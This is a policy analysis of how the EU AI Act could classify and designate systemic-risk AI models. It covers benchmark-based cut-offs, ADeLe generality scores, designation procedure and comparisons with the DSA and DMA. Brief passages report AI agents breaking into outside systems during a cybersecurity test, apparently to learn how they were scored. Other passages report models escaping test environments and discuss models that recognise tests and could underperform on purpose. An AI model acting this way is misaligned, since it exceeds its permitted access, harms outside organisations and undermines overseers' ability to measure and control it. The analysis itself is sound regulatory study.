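In the last step, the regulator picks a model that it considers to be on the border of the most advanced group and uses that model's score as the cut-off. For illustration, the experts used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. The table below applies the formula to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is above the cut-off, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is below it.

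| | Multiplier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: result | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: points | Llama 3.1 405B: result | Llama 3.1 405B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.775 | 2.015 | 0.732 | 1.903 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.561 | 1.834 | 0.359 | 1.174 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.566 | 1.302 | 0.452 | 1.040 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.939 | 1.859 | 0.829 | 1.641 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
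| **Score** | | | **1.76** | | **0.51** |

Hobbhahn and colleagues give slightly higher scores, 1.779 and 0.523, because they used unrounded multipliers. More than half of the gap between the two models' scores comes from GPQA-diamond.

This method can give a very different result from the compute presumption. The Austrian regulator estimates that the Llama model's training compute was nearly four times the 10^25 threshold, yet 12 of the 33 models scored higher. Meta could use such a result to contest the presumption. But the outcome depends on the reference model, and the experts chose GPT-4o arbitrarily. Their method only ranks models, so the regulator still has to decide how high a model must rank to count as one of the most advanced.

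They also offer a simpler version, a plain average of the four results. On that measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 0.71, GPT-4o 0.64 and Llama 3.1 405B 0.59, so the order is the same. A regulator might prefer this version because a provider or a court could check it by hand.

Running every test on every model would be wasteful, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest stopping early when a model does badly. Under their illustrative thresholds, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. Models that pass go on to GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimums of 40% and 45%, and only the remaining models take the more expensive agent tests.

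### How reliable is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether small changes to their data would reorder the models. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the results gave a tau of 0.966, so 9 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. Dropping any one benchmark gave values from 0.913 to 0.932. Dropping two gave values from 0.80 to 0.88, and about 53 pairs swapped at 0.80.

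The experts conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, which seems fair for the ranking as a whole. But the reliability of a legal cut-off depends on the few models close to it, and tau is little help in assessing those. Mistral Large scored 0.942 in the study, just below GPT-4o's 0.993. It would have crossed the cut-off with about 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond, less than the smallest error the experts simulated. A regulator could treat scores near the cut-off as inconclusive and look at other evidence.

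A larger problem is that a faulty test set-up can ruin a strong model's score. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers, came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its output limit before submitting an answer. Under the proposed early-stopping rule, its 50% on MMLU-Pro would have ended its assessment at the first test. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and present the table only as a proof of concept. The result for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, also looks wrong. It has 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, more than DeepSeek-V3, but only 8% on MMLU-Pro. Such errors also affect other models' scores, because the multipliers come from the same table.

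The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the results, and the next two for 18% and 6%. The general score therefore leaves out a good deal of the difference between models, and a model that is unusually strong in one area could have an unremarkable general score.

Providers might also want low scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish training a model to do badly on the benchmarks from testing a capable model carelessly. They would forbid training on the test questions and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it. They would also specify how to run each test, and use the regulator's result if it was substantially better than the provider's under the same method. They expect commercial reputation to help, since a low score makes a product look weak, but that deterrent may not be strong because providers can advertise results from more elaborate set-ups than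 the official one. The experts note that most of the best MMLU-Pro results come from extensive prompting.

### Scoring generality with ADeLe

Burden and colleagues address an earlier legal question, whether a model is general-purpose at all. Their approach, which uses a procedure called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), is relevant here because it measures abilities on a scale that does not depend on particular benchmarks.

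ADeLe first has a language model rate each question by how much it demands of each of several abilities, following written criteria. A logic puzzle in simple English might demand a lot of reasoning and little comprehension. The existing collection has more than 16,000 rated questions from established benchmarks, and human reviewers have checked the ratings.

The evaluator then gives the questions to the model under test and groups the results by level of demand. To measure reasoning at level 3, for example, the evaluator leaves out questions that demand more than level 3 of any other ability, so that a failure probably reflects weak reasoning. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, the same convention METR uses for time horizons. A statistical model trained on the results can also predict which new questions the AI model will get right. The accuracy score for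 these predictions is typically 0.85 or higher, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

For the AI Act, Burden and colleagues selected four areas from a list of 14 abilities derived from research on intelligence: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They applied the method to existing results for 15 models and averaged the scores.

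| Model | Average ability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 4.13 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 |

The two distilled models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, learned from the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They score above GPT-4o and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. This is good evidence that tests can detect differences in ability that don't show up in parameter counts, at least for abilities like these.

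The type of average made little difference, but the cut-off mattered a lot. Eight of the 15 models would count as general-purpose at 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues recommend no official figure, but they describe 4.0 as a level that fits people's intuitions and name GPT-4o as a model that passes it, although their table gives GPT-4o 3.90. Cut-offs this high also conflict with the Act. Llama 3.1 405B would not be general-purpose at 4.0, yet it counts as one of the most advanced general-purpose models under the compute presumption. Recital 98 gives one billion parameters as a sign of generality, but a Llama model of that size scores 1.61.

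The scale would be more useful to a regulator if its levels had a fixed meaning. Burden and colleagues propose calibrating it against people, so that one person in ten could answer a level 1 question, one in a hundred a level 2 question, and so on. On that scale, o1's average would correspond to questions that about one person in 200,000 could answer. Nobody could test enough people to confirm this directly, so the top of the scale would rest on statistical extrapolation and expert judgement, and the evidence would be weakest for the most advanced models.

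### Adding tests for harm

Vanschoren, who also worked on the benchmark proposal, argues that a model can be highly capable without posing a high risk, and can pose a risk without being at the frontier. He proposes a "dual trigger" for the systemic-risk tier that combines capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful content or behaves in harmful ways. The safety benchmarks would cover the four risks singled out in the third draft of the Code of Practice, which are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

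He would limit costs by testing in two stages. Every general-purpose model would first take cheap capability tests and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a minimum capability level, and those intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo thorough safety testing. Most others would be exempt from this second stage.

Vanschoren did not test this scheme on any models. He relies on evidence from existing benchmarks, which he finds uneven. Tests for cyberattack skills are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One survey lists 144 sets of safety tests, but many are very narrow, and much of the field concentrates on bias and offensive content instead of the risks in the code. On AI Luminate, a 12-hazard benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons, many models gave unsafe responses more than 10%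 of the time.

The proposal's two tiers can miss models that safety benchmarks are supposed to find. A model with mediocre general ability but unusual skill in designing toxic chemicals would score too low on the capability screen to be flagged, show no sign of manipulation or loss of control, and skip the chemical weapons tests unless its provider intended it for a sensitive use. Adding a few inexpensive questions on weapons and cyberattacks to the first tier would fix much of this problem.

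Using safety benchmarks also raises a legal difficulty, because point (e) refers to evaluations of capabilities and many of these benchmarks measure willingness. A model that agrees to explain how to build a bomb fails such a benchmark even if it gets the chemistry wrong and could do little harm. One that knows the chemistry can pass by refusing, although users who download it may be able to remove the refusal by further training. The Commission already disregards safety mitigations when a provider contests the compute presumption. Doing the same here would mean testing models with their refusals disabled.

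### What happened to the tests in 2026

Hobbhahn and colleagues expected their benchmarks to become saturated, which they define as the three best models scoring within one percentage point of the highest possible score. They would then replace the saturated benchmark. They already suspected that HumanEval was saturated and that MMLU-Pro might be close, but HumanEval did not meet their definition, since the best results in their table were 97%, 95% and 94%. Benchmarks can contain faulty questions that no model will get right, so scores can stop being informative well below 100%. The experts would let the regulator treat a lower score as the maximum in such cases.

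Later findings about SWE-bench Verified, their main test of agents, show how large this effect can be. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. An agent that solved everything correctly might therefore score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rated the benchmark "Flawed". A representative subset of 50 problems, which Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested to save money, would contain about eight with faulty checks.

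The formula's maximum score is 4.90, which requires perfect results on all four benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025. As models approach the maximum, their ranking depends on differences of only a few correct answers, and no reference model can provide a meaningful threshold.

Results for agents also depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model, manages its memory and lets it act. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported two scores for the same model on the same interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A cut-off of 80% would have put the model in the tier or left it out depending on the harness.

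Hobbhahn and colleagues want every provider to use a similar basic harness, with tools for running commands and editing code, because they need only the differences between models. This suits a definition based on comparison with the most advanced models, but it is less suited to judging danger, since an attacker would use the best harness available. Point (e) refers to "the tools it has access to" without specifying whether the Commission should test models with a basic harness or the best one available.

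METR's time horizons have similar problems. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical assumption, which reduced its figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its current task set has too few long tasks. In June it published three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that they were not robust. If the Commission had set a cut-off in hours between the lowest and highest of these, the model's status would have depended on which figure it used. Time horizons remain good evidence that autonomy has increased quickly, and they can separate models that are far apart, but they cannot yet support a precise legal cut-off for the most autonomous models.

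The hardest problem to fix may be that models can recognise when they are being tested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents' main motive appeared to be finding out how the test was scored, so they were evidently acting on the knowledge that they were being scored. This does not show that they hid any abilities, but a model that can tell when it is being scored could in principle do so.

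The safeguards in the benchmark proposal address providers that want low scores, and would do little about a model that underperforms on its own. Safety benchmarks are easier for a model to game than capability benchmarks, because it only has to behave well during the test. To fake weakness on a capability test, it has to give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. Vanschoren recommends two measures that would partly address this problem. He wants human experts to probe models with attacks that they adapt as they go (red-teaming), and he wants monitoring to continue after release.

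### Keeping the tests up to date

To deal with saturation, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose an update every six months, in which an expert group would retire saturated benchmarks, add new ones, choose a new reference model and revise the instructions for running the tests. The regulator could also keep some questions secret so that models could not learn the answers in training, but providers could then no longer run those tests themselves to find out whether their model is in the tier.

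Research organisations already maintain similar composite indices. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, replaced its Intelligence Index with a new version in September 2026. The Commission could adopt such an index or build its own. One bad benchmark distorts the result less when it is part of an index than when it is the only test, and the 2025 robustness checks support this.

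Updating an index takes work that the proposal mostly leaves to the regulator. If a new benchmark replaces an old one, the formula needs results on the new one from a wide range of models, including older models that their providers may have withdrawn. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled a few gaps in their table with statistical estimates, and the gaps would grow with each update. ADeLe would reduce this burden because evaluators can change the questions and keep the same scale.

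Even if benchmarks are refreshed, a provider can run them only once it has a model to test, whereas it can estimate compute before training starts. If the tier were based on test results, some models would therefore be identified late, possibly after the large pre-training run, when the Act's duties on risk should already apply.

### A bar that rises with the best models

The Act's standard for high-impact capabilities is relative, so any test of them needs a cut-off that moves. Hobbhahn and colleagues would raise theirs at each update, and accept that some models would then drop out of the tier. They considered GPT-4o a suitable example of a reference model for February 2025, but thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July.

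The table shows how much the choice of reference model matters. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models are in the most advanced group. The table does not include o1, but an earlier version, o1-preview, scored 2.79. With o1-preview as the reference, only o1-preview and o3-mini remain in the group. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five others would drop out within months, without any change in what they can do.

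The trend has continued. Epoch AI, in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), scored that model at 167 on its index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. A model that matched the best in the world in August 2025 would be 17 points behind about a year later. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on the Act, similarly says it may update the compute threshold so that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models".

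There are good reasons for a relative standard. New and poorly understood risks are most likely to appear in the most capable models, and regulators have limited staff. Raising the threshold also spares smaller companies from duties written for the leading developers. And if dozens of models can already do something dangerous, one more adds less risk than the first did.

But the harm a model can do does not depend on its rank. Suppose a model in 2025 could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. A model with the same ability in 2027 could do so just as well, even if it ranked fortieth in the world, and it might well be cheaper to run or free to download. The argument that one more such model adds little risk would apply equally to each of the forty, so a relative standard could end up covering none of them. Company safety frameworks and some laws outside the EU instead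 set fixed thresholds for particular dangerous abilities.

Designation could reduce the problem, depending on which comparison the Commission makes. Article 51(1)(b) requires capabilities equivalent to high-impact capabilities, a standard that moves as the leading models improve. Recital 111 instead compares a designated model with models "captured by the set threshold", which has stayed at 10^25 FLOP. On the recital's wording, the Commission could designate a model because it matches an ordinary model trained just above that threshold, even if both are far behind the leading models. The recital cannot override the article, but it could help the Commission argue for a lower bar than the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests.

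## How does the Commission designate a model, and has it used the power?

The AI Act gives the European Commission two powers to designate a model. Article 52(4) lets it designate a model based on the Annex XIII criteria, and Article 52(1) lets it designate a model that presents systemic risks but whose provider has not notified it. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, explains that some models meet the requirements for the systemic-risk tier without the Commission knowing, or without the provider telling it.

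A model below the compute threshold that performed as well as the leading ones could fall under either power. The Commission would probably prefer Article 52(4), because Annex XIII lists the factors to consider, while no law yet specifies which tests prove high-impact capabilities. The choice also matters to the provider, who can request reassessment only if the designation was made under paragraph 4, according to the European Commission's online text of Article 52.

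### From suspicion to alert

The AI Office can act on its own monitoring or on a tip. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists three channels that the Commission opened when enforcement began in August 2026: a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. All three are for suspected violations. They are not well suited to warnings about a capable model below the compute threshold, which may break no rule, but the AI Office could still act on such a warning.

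The scientific panel can send a qualified alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of members to support an alert, which is 31 of the panel's 60. Members may prepare alerts on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

Panel members can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. A third of the panel, or 20 members, must support the request, and it must come from a rapporteur, a member the Commission has appointed to lead a task. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request disproportionate or sees a risk to confidentiality. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors see the answer. The regulation provides for two contributors per task, so 31 members might have to vote on an alert when only three of them have seen the confidential evidence.

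### The cross-reference in Article 52(4)

Article 90(1) of the Act lets the panel issue an alert when it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (point (a)) or that a model meets the Article 51 conditions for the systemic-risk tier (point (b)). Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model after an alert under point (a) but does not mention point (b), although point (b) looks like the natural ground for designation.

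Read literally, the cross-reference prevents the Commission from designating a model on the basis of a panel warning that the model belongs in the tier. Other parts of the Act contradict this reading. Article 51(1)(b) refers to a qualified alert without restricting its grounds, and Recital 113 provides for alerts about models that "should possibly be classified" as posing systemic risk. The cross-reference is therefore probably a drafting mistake, though it remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

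If the wording is deliberate, it excludes the alerts that deal most directly with classification, and the Act gives no reason for doing so. One possible reason is that a designation declares that a model presents systemic risks, and a warning about a concrete risk is better evidence of that than a warning about test scores.

The mistake should do little harm, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and Article 52 does not limit the information it may use. If the panel issued an alert under point (b), the Commission could cite its own initiative as the legal basis, which would deny the provider an easy argument in court. The panel could also rely on both grounds when its evidence supports both.

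### Requests for information and tests

An alert matters more for the investigation that follows it. Under Article 90(2), once the panel has sent an alert, the Commission may use its investigative powers to assess the matter. Without one, the powers have narrower purposes:

- Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that a provider must keep, and any further information it needs to check whether the provider complies with the Act.
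- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model that is already in the tier.

Neither article clearly covers whether a model below the compute threshold should enter the tier. The Commission could argue that it is checking whether the provider should have notified it about the model. Its own guidelines weaken that argument, since they limit the duty to notify to models above the threshold and some large modifications. An alert under point (b) would avoid the problem, because the Commission would then be assessing whether the model meets the conditions for the tier.

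When the Commission can order an evaluation, it has extensive access to the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the rules, which entered into force on 10 August 2026. The Commission can demand source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure hosting the model. It can ask for all the access that the provider's own staff have, and more. It can also have the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, and appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a public call. With the weights, evaluators could train away a model's refusals and measure what it can do without them. But the rules cover only evaluations under Article 92 and proceedings that may lead to a fine, so they add no power to test a model to decide whether to designate it.

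### What a provider outside the tier must hold

The Commission most needs information about models outside the tier, but the duties to supply it are lightest for those models. The table compares the evidence available for three kinds of model.

| Evidence | Closed model outside the tier | Open-source model outside the tier | Model in the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, training data, compute and energy use | Provider must document it and supply it on request | No duty to document it, but the weights and architecture must be public | Provider must document it and supply it on request |
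| Evaluation results | No duty to hold them | No duty to hold them | Provider must document them and supply them on request |
| Summary of training content | Provider must publish it | Provider must publish it | Provider must publish it |
| Number of users | No duty to hold it | No duty to hold it | No duty to hold it |
| Tests by the AI Office without an order | Same access as a customer | Anyone can download the model and test it | Depends on how the provider releases the model |

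The most serious gap is in evaluation results. Annex XI requires all providers subject to the documentation duty to describe how they built a model, but only providers of systemic-risk models must describe how they tested it and what they found. A sub-threshold model that deserves designation would be identifiable mainly from its test results, which its provider need not have. Many providers publish benchmark scores to attract customers, but they choose which ones, and they have little commercial reason to publish tests of dangerous abilities.

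Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties only if they publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) confirms that the duties on copyright and training summaries still apply to these providers.

The exemption ends when a model enters the tier, so the provider does not have to document the model's data and compute until after the Commission has made the decision for which it wanted that documentation. By then the provider may not have the records. The Commission cannot recover them from the weights, which show how many parameters a model has but not how much data or compute was used to train it.

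The AI Office can still test an open model thoroughly without anyone's permission, whereas a closed model's provider can detect testing, limit requests or close the account. An open model with poor documentation may therefore be easier to assess on point (e) of Annex XIII, which covers tested abilities, than a closed model with complete documentation. If an open-source provider later complained that the Commission had ignored the quality of its training data, the Commission could reply that the provider had been free to supply the details.

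### The hearing, the decision and its review

A provider's right to be heard before a designation comes from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, not from Article 52 of the AI Act. Article 41 requires EU bodies to hear people before taking individual measures that would adversely affect them, and to give reasons for their decisions. Article 94 of the AI Act also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, including at least ten working days to comment, except in urgent cases. But Article 94 is in the chapter on enforcement, so a provider and the Commission could disagree about whether it applies to designation.

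Providers facing a fine have clearer rights than those facing designation. Under the implementing act of July 2026, they get at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the documents those findings rely on. The Commission could follow the same steps for designations, which would delay them by some weeks and make them harder to overturn.

Article 52 gives the provider no time to adjust to the extra duties, although the Act's grace period for models released before August 2025 may still apply.

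A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed since the decision. Its reasons must be "objective, detailed and new" and must have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait six months from that decision before asking again.

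The most obvious new reason for reassessment would be that the leading models had moved far ahead, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. Designations do not expire, so a model could stay in the tier long after stronger models had replaced it if nobody asked the Commission to reassess it.

The provider can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and normally has two months to do so. The designation stays in force during the case unless the Court suspends it. The Court, which has already reviewed designations under the EU's laws on digital platforms, often takes more than a year to decide. It judges a decision on the facts at the time the Commission made it, so a provider could not win merely because its model had since fallen behind other models.

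### What must the Commission prove?

To designate a model, the Commission must show that it is general-purpose and that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, whereas the provider of a model above the compute threshold bears the burden of showing that it does not belong in the tier. Whether the Commission must also show that a model it designates poses a systemic risk is disputed.

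Even the requirement that a model be general-purpose could cause difficulty, because the definition excludes models still only in research or development. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. The Commission considers that a provider's duties start with the large pre-training run, which suggests it believes a model can be in the systemic-risk tier before release. A provider could argue that the definition excludes such a model, and no court has decided the question.

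The Act does not set a standard of proof. The EU courts do not redo the Commission's complex technical judgements, but they do examine the evidence. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice required evidence to be accurate, reliable and consistent, to include everything relevant to the assessment, and to be capable of supporting the Commission's conclusions. A designation based on one benchmark would be easy to challenge under this standard, because scores depend heavily on the software around a model. The Commission would do better to use several tests, repeat them and run the leading models under the same conditions.

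Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification. They would also require a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). Otherwise, they write, all of the most advanced models would count as posing systemic risk, even one whose near-perfect guardrails made the risk negligible.

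The opposing interpretation relies on the wording of Article 51(1). A model enters the tier if it meets "any of the following conditions", and the condition in point (a) concerns only its capabilities. Hacker and his co-authors acknowledge that the text seems at first to support this interpretation. The purpose of the tier also supports it. Providers in the tier must assess their models' risks, and it would make little sense to require proof of those risks before anyone had to look for them. The Commission's guidelines also support it, since they do not let a provider leave the tier by showing that its safety measures work.

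Article 52(2) lets a provider show that, "exceptionally", a model with high-impact capabilities does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. This supports Hacker and his co-authors, since the provision would be pointless if capabilities and systemic risk were the same thing. But it treats the absence of risk as an exception for the provider to establish, so the Commission does not have to prove the risk first. The literal reading therefore seems better for models that enter the tier through their capabilities, subject to this exception.

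The case for requiring proof of risk is stronger when the Commission designates a model. Article 52(4) refers to designating a model "as presenting systemic risks", and the exception in Article 52(2) applies only to models that meet the capability condition. If the Commission did not have to show a risk, the provider's only formal opportunity to disprove one before the decision would be the general right to be heard. A cautious Commission would show that the model meets every element of the definition.

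That would affect the kind of evidence it needs. Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities:

- The type of risk exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude most risks, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models.
- The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have but do not have to themselves, such as writing text.

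They would prefer a broader definition but conclude that the second meaning fits the law best. Under that meaning, the Commission would have to show, for instance, that a model gives someone planning a chemical attack significantly more help than less advanced models do. Benchmark scores would not be enough. A controlled study could measure the difference by giving some participants the candidate model and others an older one. A model below the compute threshold but with frontier-level skill in chemistry might meet this test. A popular chatbot with an ordinary political bias would not, because less advanced models have the same bias.

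Hacker and his co-authors regard this result as a flaw in the law. They point to older image models that people have used to make sexualised deepfakes, and argue that such models can cause serious harm across society without being advanced. They recommend defining systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and stating separately which providers have the extra duties. The cut-offs could be compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. This would let legislators exempt small companies from the duties for practical reasons without claiming that their models pose no systemic risk.

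### The record up to December 2026

No designation, qualified alert or list of systemic-risk models under the AI Act was publicly known by early December 2026. For alerts, this is only weak evidence that none were issued, because the panel's rules require it to publish opinions and recommendations but do not mention alerts. A designation should be more visible, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

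The Commission has not published a list of systemic-risk models, although the tier is not empty. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions in the August 2026 requests for information. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for the list and allows the Commission to protect trade secrets, but a model's name is rarely secret once it is on sale. Without a list, researchers cannot tell which capable models are missing from the tier, so they cannot suggest candidates for designation.

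The power to designate has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not compel providers to supply information until August 2026. It also had no scientific panel to alert it until it appointed one on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). These gaps explain some of the delay. The Commission had also chosen not to develop the criteria, which an internal note of February 2026 listed among the work it was de-prioritising.

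Since August 2026, enforcement has focused on providers' conduct, with little visible attention to which models belong in the systemic-risk tier. The first requests for information went to Chinese and other companies, according to Arab 48, and did not imply that the recipients had broken any rule. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office expects them to have checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria.

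The Commission sent a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said information requests were always the first step and formal investigations were possible. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. Only providers in the systemic-risk tier must report serious incidents, so the Commission is likely to know even less about models below the threshold.

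### Who would do the work?

The panel has the expertise to advise on classification. Its members include Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who earlier wrote proposals for measuring capability and generality at the Commission's request. The Commission's page on the panel lists advice on classification and evaluation methods among its core tasks, along with alerts. The rules allow at most 60 members, who serve for 24 months alongside other jobs, mostly in universities.

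The scientific panel spent its first months mainly on incidents. At a special meeting on 9 October, it discussed models that had escaped human control and whether models were becoming harder to monitor. It then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, on 23 November, members were still defining the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The meeting summary does not mention classification or designation.

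The capacity of the AI Office itself is harder to judge. Its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also on the panel. The Commission's enforcement announcements do not say how many of its staff evaluate models. That number matters because the same people would presumably have to examine the replies of more than 30 companies, follow up the incidents and build the case for any designation. The panel's members could help with testing, but the Commission would have to draft the decision and defend it in court.

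### The politics of the threshold

The AI Office's workload also depends on the compute threshold, which determines how many models enter the tier without a Commission decision. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can veto such an act but cannot amend it. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold, but they cannot impose one under this procedure.

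EU legislators could have changed the figure themselves when they amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus in 2026, but they left it unchanged. The European Commission's consolidated text marks passages the Omnibus added or changed, and it marks none in Articles 51 and 52. Legal 500 describes the main changes as later dates for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools, which suggests Annex XIII is unchanged too.

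Supporters of a higher threshold can argue that a regulator with few evaluators should concentrate on the most advanced models. The incidents of 2026 have made lighter rules harder to defend. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil-society groups describe that year as a seismic shift in systemic risk and call on the Commission to use all its enforcement powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

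Recital 111, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for the threshold to change over time and for benchmarks and indicators to supplement it. The February 2026 note gave priority to the threshold and set the criteria aside. The reason is more likely political than a lack of research, since the JRC (2025) had coordinated studies on both. A higher threshold would give companies immediate relief, while clearer criteria could bring more of them into the tier.

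If the Commission raised the threshold before making the designation criteria more precise, it would probably have to designate separately each model between the old and new thresholds that it wanted to keep in the tier, and prove its case using the existing criteria.

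## How have similar designation powers worked in other fields?

Regulators already use powers like the AI Act's on online services and financial companies. The European Commission designates online services under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, both adopted in 2022. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, has been able to designate financial companies that are not banks for more than a decade.

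### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates companies that carry or search online content. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, such as yearly outside audits and assessments of the risks they pose to society. These duties begin only after the Commission designates the service. The Commission must establish that the service is a platform or search engine with enough users, but it does not have to show that the service is harmful. Companies supply the evidence, because the law requires them to publish their user numbers every six months.

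The Commission designated the first 17 platforms and two search engines on 25 April 2023, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) reports a new total of 28 and a January 2027 compliance deadline for the three services.

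ChatGPT's designation took much longer than its user numbers alone would suggest. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT's search feature as 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold. On 22 October 2025, OpenAI published a new figure of 120.4 million. The Commission designated ChatGPT just over ten months later, when the latest figure was about 159.1 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives a figure of about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

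The difficulty was deciding whether ChatGPT is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) called the numerical case "unambiguous" and argued that a service can be a search engine even if it writes answers instead of listing links. The Commission eventually described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer queries. The AI Act could cause a similar delay, since the Commission must decide whether a model is general-purpose before designating it.

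Companies can still challenge a designation in court when it is based on a user count. Zalando, a fashion retailer designated in the first round, argued that the Commission should count only the users who had seen listings from outside sellers. The EU's General Court rejected its case in September 2025, partly because Zalando could not separate those users from the rest. The Commission can revoke a service's designation if it stays below 45 million users for a year, according to Search Engine Journal.

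### Designation below the thresholds under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act deals with competition. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 3(1) sets three conditions:

- The company must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market.
- Its service must be an important gateway for businesses to reach end users.
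- Its position must be entrenched and durable, or likely to become so soon.

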